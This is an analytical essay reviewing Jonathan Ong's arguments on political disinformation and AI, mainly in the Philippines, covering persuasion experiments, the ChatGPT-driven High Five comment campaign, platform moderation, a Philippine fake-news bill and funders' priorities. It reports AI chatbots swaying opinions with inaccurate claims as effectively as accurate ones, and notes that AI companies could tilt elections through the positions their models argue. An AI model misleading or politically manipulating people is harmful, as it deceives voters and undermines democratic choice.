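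The results that are hardest for sceptics to explain come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

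The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. People can therefore end up misinformed even when they listen to reasons, as Ong and Donovan insist they do.

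When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a scale of agreement with a policy, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point effect does not mean that 1.9% of voters switched sides. Even so, a small effect that lasts for months could matter in a close race if a campaign reached enough people.

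The difficulty is reaching people. The chatbot conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for paid research. The failures of High Five and of the operations Graphika reviewed are compatible with the chatbot results, because scrolling past a short comment is very different from agreeing to a conversation. The claim that AI content does not persuade is wrong for sustained conversations with current models. It is still plausible for mass-posted comments and crude videos, although nobody has measured their effect on votes.

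### Is AI the root cause?

None of these experiments refutes Ong's main claim. A chatbot can be highly persuasive, but somebody still has to decide to use it for a candidate and pay for it. Simon and Altay similarly think politicians' willingness to lie mattered more than AI in recent elections, and they worry that attention to AI distracts from threats such as voter disenfranchisement and attacks on journalists.

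*Beyond the deepfake hype* argues that attributing Robert Fico's victory in Slovakia's 2023 election to a deepfake plays down the conditions that had already made the country receptive to his pro-Putin message. Many commentators had treated the election as the first swung by a deepfake. The article also warns that critics of the panic over fake news may have gone too far in the other direction.

That warning applies to Ong's argument too. It is hard to imagine an election in which AI would count as the root cause, since there will always be an older grievance or a politician willing to exploit it, so the claim that AI is not the root cause is hard to dispute but not very informative. A factor that is not the root cause can still decide a close election, and it may be easier to change than poverty or distrust of the press. Ong and Jackson do not estimate how much of the problem would remain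 if AI tools were harder to misuse, which they would need to do to show that AI gets too much attention.

The 2026 experiments also count against the view that technology only amplifies what people already believe, because a model persuaded some people who started on the other side. The 48% figure may not hold for loyalties as deep as those to the Marcos or Duterte families, since the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive.

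The companies that supply the models could be a bigger problem for Ong's account. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics, so an AI company doesn't need fake accounts or influencers to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions their models argue for. Ong and Jackson accept that technology companies should bear some responsibility for disinformation, but their case for looking beyond those companies is based on an industry in which politicians and consultants choose the message.

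## What does Ong want AI developers, platforms, governments and funders to do?

Ong holds politicians and consultants responsible for the disinformation business, so he wants less effort spent on individual posts and more on the people who pay for them. Nearly all his recommendations concern disinformation in general or social media. AI comes up twice, in one sentence of the MediaWell essay that extends his argument to AI and in a warning about AI governance that a newspaper columnist attributes to him and Dean Jackson. Ong and Jackson wrote most of the recommendations together and often present them as the wishes of activists they consulted.

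### Platforms

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and dismantle other safety systems. In *Tech Bro Power Play*, Divon and Ong (2025) object that Meta is no longer just an American platform, since seven of Facebook's ten largest markets are in Asia. They ask Meta for decentralised moderation centres, staffed by well-resourced experts who speak the region's languages and understand its politics. They do not mention generative AI.

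Their examples come mainly from the Middle East. They write that Meta lacked moderators fluent in Arabic dialects and Hebrew, and that during the 2021 Israel-Gaza war it removed posts documenting human rights violations while incitement kept circulating. They have little faith in Community Notes, the user-written corrections that Meta chose over professional fact-checks, because partisans in polarised regions fight over the notes.

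Divon and Ong also criticise how technology companies' grants have made newsrooms and nonprofits dependent on them. After 2016, many of these organisations changed their missions to win the money. In the Philippines, even legal advocacy groups applied for grants to support media literacy during elections. Divon and Ong expect such groups to suffer most from Meta's retreat.

A week later, in their essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ong and Jackson complained that donors favour fact-checking too much. The two positions are compatible, because fact-checking can receive too large a share of the money and still leave a gap when it suddenly disappears. Divon and Ong concede that doing the right thing rarely aligns with profit, but they do not propose a way to make Meta pay for better moderation.

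Generative AI strengthens the case for local-language staff. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of creators in India and of people who counter influence campaigns in Taiwan. They found that AI helped propagandists communicate across languages and evade detection by humans and algorithms. Fluent moderators would have been less useful against Operation High Five, the ChatGPT comment campaign in the 2025 Philippine midterms, because its short comments were unremarkable one at a time. The accounts that posted them were much more suspicious.

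### AI developers

Ong makes no recommendation to AI developers in any statement found so far, so what he would ask of them has to be inferred. He holds strategists and politicians most responsible, so he would probably want developers to help identify clients. For example, he would probably want OpenAI to share its unpublished evidence on High Five with Philippine investigative reporters, so that they could look for whoever paid.

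His demand for regional expertise would apply too, since a reviewer has to know that "Princess Fiona" means Sara Duterte before a batch of ogre jokes looks like a political campaign. His criticism of Meta's grants suggests that he would also object if an AI company paid newsrooms to teach people to spot deepfakes, because the company would again be choosing the remedy and leaving voters to do the detection. None of these measures would cover a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

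### Governments

Ong and Jackson mostly warn against giving governments more power over speech. They reject techno-legal solutions, which rely on platform tools or on laws controlling online content, because in many countries the courts, regulators and legislators are hostile to democracy. They cite "fake news" laws in Asia and Africa that restrict the press. They are writing about disinformation in general, and they think Trump's re-election should make richer democracies take their argument seriously too.

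Brazil is a partial exception. In the 2022 elections, civil society coalitions partnered with the country's electoral court, which in Ong and Jackson's words "acted decisively" to limit disinformation. They add that activists elsewhere cannot count on such a partner. Angelo (2026), in *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground*, reports that Brazilians at the pair's workshops debated with sceptical colleagues from Thailand and India whether the partnership was wise. Ong and Jackson do not say how much disinformation the court stopped, or how activists can tell a trustworthy institution from a dangerous one. A reasonable test would be whether the institution is independent of the politicians who benefit from disinformation.

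The current Philippine proposal does poorly on that test. On 3 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, by 286 votes to three. Its lead author is the House majority leader, Sandro Marcos, the president's son. According to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026), the bill targets troll farms, bot networks, fake account syndicates and foreign-backed influence operations. It also covers AI-made images, video and audio released without disclosure in order to mislead the public. Offenders would face six to 12 years in prison and fines of up to two million pesos, about US$32,500.

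The bill exempts journalism, satire, academic work and criticism of the government, but 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a statement against it, according to *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026). Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank of which Ong is executive director, compared the bill's safeguards to those in the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which the authorities have since used to prosecute government critics. Marcos called the concerns "actually very valid" but denied wanting to censor.

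Some supporters compare the bill to Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods, known as POFMA. Ong told Cepeda that such a law would not work in the Philippines. Ang and Zhang (2024) cite a 2023 study that found POFMA effective in reducing the risks from online falsehoods, but they note that corrections achieve less when people keep spreading debunked claims. Even if POFMA works in Singapore, Daduya would still be concerned about how Philippine officials would use the power.

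Ong and Cabañes's fieldwork suggests another weakness in the bill. The bill punishes people who finance or direct false information as well as those who post it, so it covers clients and strategists, but prosecutors would have to prove what those people knew. Cepeda reports that a conviction requires actual knowledge that the information is false. Josalee Deinla, a human rights lawyer interviewed in CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), says reckless disregard for the truth would be enough. Under either standard, it would probably be easier to convict the worker who typed the message, because politicians in the Manila campaigns did not approve posts or read reports. Deinla also objects that individuals face prison while platforms face only administrative penalties and written warnings.

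The bill's AI clause covers only images, video and audio, so it might not apply to the High Five operation, which used ChatGPT for text. Many of the operation's comments were also praise or ridicule rather than statements that a court could find false.

Investigators do have a practical reason to want a new law. Melvin Matibag, director of the National Bureau of Investigation, said in May 2026 that the bureau had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts since he took office but had no legal basis for pursuing troll farms. He explained that existing law covers cybercrimes such as scams (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). Police could therefore investigate a deepfake of President Marcos promoting an online trading platform (Fortune, 2025), but a paid campaign of fake admirers is not a scam in that sense. Ong and Jackson do not explain how the authorities should deal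 with such a campaign without new powers over content.

In early September 2026 the bill was still awaiting Senate approval. The responsible committee had lost its chair in a leadership shake-up in June, and by August it had not begun discussing the Senate's own bills on the subject. One of those bills would let a Justice Department office order takedowns, including preventive ones. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) found that several proposals before Congress would expose journalists whom courts found liable to the maximum penalties. Some media advocates want lawmakers to work on a broad framework for responsible AI instead, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

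Ong also wants governments to confront foreign powers, including allies, that target their citizens. He made this case in the article *Targeted Countries Should Demand Accountability from the Pentagon*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine, when most Filipinos had access to no other vaccine.

### PR firms and their clients

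Ong and Jackson want civil society to pressure the industry directly. They call for activists to expose politicians' ties to "shady PR firms", scrutinise the digital advertising of illiberal politicians, and sue people who target and harass journalists. They also support labour activism that would make exploitative digital jobs less attractive. These proposals concern the disinformation economy as a whole, not AI.

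In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, 2025), the two argue that exposing a campaign takes deep investigation. Investigators often need to combine online and offline methods to find both the people who ordered it and those who carried it out. Donors tend to encourage social media monitoring, which cannot fully replace investigative journalism or ethnography. High Five supports their point, since OpenAI traced it to a firm through monitoring but did not publicly identify a client.

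Reporters and ethnographers can persuade people to talk, but they cannot order a firm to disclose its records. A court hearing a lawsuit sometimes can, but only because it has state power. Ong and Jackson's programme therefore also relies on state power, exercised by judges. That is a real risk in the Philippines, where officials have already used criminal libel against critics.

Angelo reports that their 2026 journal article also discusses boycotts such as Sleeping Giants Brazil, which target the advertising revenue of disinformation sites. A boycott could have hurt a clickbait company like Twinmark but would have little effect on a firm that a politician pays directly.

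Disclosure rules would be a more limited use of the law. For example, lawmakers could extend the approval rule for politicians' television advertisements to paid social media content without requiring an official to decide what is true. This seems compatible with Ong's position, since he objects to legal controls on content but has also complained about the trade's lack of regulation. Deinla also thinks it makes sense to regulate political advertising and the systems that amplify content.

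But people who hide their campaigns are unlikely to obey a disclosure rule. The Philippine election commission already required campaigns to disclose AI use in online materials for the 2025 elections, VERA Files reports, but the public learned of High Five from OpenAI. People who campaign openly may have better reasons to comply. Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

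Better digital jobs might draw away fake account operators, but they would do less to attract strategists and influencers, who usually have other jobs. If operators become scarce or expensive, agencies also have another reason to automate their work with generative AI, a complication Ong and Jackson do not discuss.

### Funders

Ong and Jackson's most detailed advice is for the foundations and governments that fund work against disinformation. It comes from a project, described in *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong* (Ong and Jackson, 2026), that ran from 2022 to 2024 and involved over 100 civil society leaders, technology policy experts and researchers. According to UMass Amherst, the project spanned 13 countries. The Carnegie essay reports that 93 people attended three workshops, the team interviewed 17 key members of election coalitions, and 25 people answered a follow-up survey.

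Participants complained that donors in richer countries impose standard projects on groups with other skills. A legal watchdog, for example, might have to take up fact-checking, share its data through a cumbersome tool and lay off staff after the election, even if the project succeeded. Many Philippine activists felt pushed into fact-checking, where they competed with their peers for the same audience. Brazilian coalitions were more varied, with members including Greenpeace and work ranging from community outreach to advertising reform.

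One participant said of donors' preference for tools that scale, "It's not sexy to do community dialogues." Another, from Brazil, called the focus on foreign influence "a war that doesn't deal with our problems" and ranked it about 73rd among local priorities. The lab had published similar complaints in a 2024 report, *Custom Built*. Ong announced that report in *Invitation/new study*, where he wrote of an "illusion of inclusion" in a field where technology companies and foreign ministries largely set the priorities. NYSEAN's *Reforming Tech & Democracy Programs for the Global Majority* summarises the report's case against "parachute" programmes, which arrive for an election or crisis and can disrupt longer-term work.

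Ong and Jackson want donors to fund broad coalitions whose members pursue different strategies, and to keep supporting them between elections. They want more aid to go directly to local organisations. They also ask for research led from the Global Majority, with fellowships for activists and roles for researchers inside the projects.

Much of the money has since disappeared. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in early 2025. That November, *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* (Jackson, 2025) described a funding gap too large to fill realistically. The Carnegie essay asks American foundations to play a bigger role. But if total funding shrinks, longer grants will mean fewer recipients, and Ong and Jackson do not say which groups should go unfunded.

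According to Angelo, the 2026 article ends with a warning that governments rushing into AI governance are preparing to repeat the old mistakes by treating the Global South as a testing ground, ignoring local voices and expecting better technology to solve problems of power and inequality. The emphasis on AI may be partly Angelo's, because he does not quote the passage, his column mixes Ong and Jackson's arguments with his own, and the article's abstract does not mention AI. The warning is still consistent with Ong and Jackson's other work. A donor who pays for a deepfake detector and then leaves after the election would be making the mistake that the workshop participants described.

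Luminate, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Open Society Foundations funded the project. Angelo notes that these are the kind of donors the article criticises, and that Ong and Jackson are open about the constraints this placed on their work. Their conclusions are critical of donors, so the funding does not obviously explain them. The choice of participants is a more likely source of bias. Many depend on grants, so they would benefit from longer funding with fewer conditions whether or not it reduced disinformation.

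### Speed and evidence

Community work is slow. Angelo describes campaigns to change public narratives that take two years to show results. Generative AI makes content quick and cheap to produce, and local organisers cannot answer thousands of AI-written comments one by one.

Ong and Jackson argue that community dialogue builds trust outside the big cities and so weakens disinformation in ways that distant fact-checkers cannot. If that is right, the dialogue has to happen before a fake appears, which is a good argument for funding it between elections. It would be least useful where trusted local people spread the disinformation. Politicians can also court the local leaders whom voters trust, such as those in Cebu's mountain districts. Ong and Jackson's two essays do not address the speed of AI production.

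They argue that donors who want randomised trials in the Global Majority should build them into the programmes they fund, and should not ignore other kinds of research in the meantime. They cite a 2023 review of 155 studies of measures against disinformation, which found that more than 80% of the studies took place in the Global North. Lanuza and colleagues also accept that experiments can show whether a measure works, but say experiments cannot uncover the hidden production of disinformation or explain why some stories appeal to people.

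Each part of the programme would need its own measure of success. For exposure, researchers could count the paying clients an investigation identified and check whether the firms involved kept their political contracts. For community dialogue, a funder could choose similar villages, hold the dialogues in a random half of them before an election and in the rest afterwards, and compare how many people in each group believed particular false stories. The workshops, interviews and survey behind Ong and Jackson's advice included no such trial, so they are much better evidence of what activists want to do than of how well it works.
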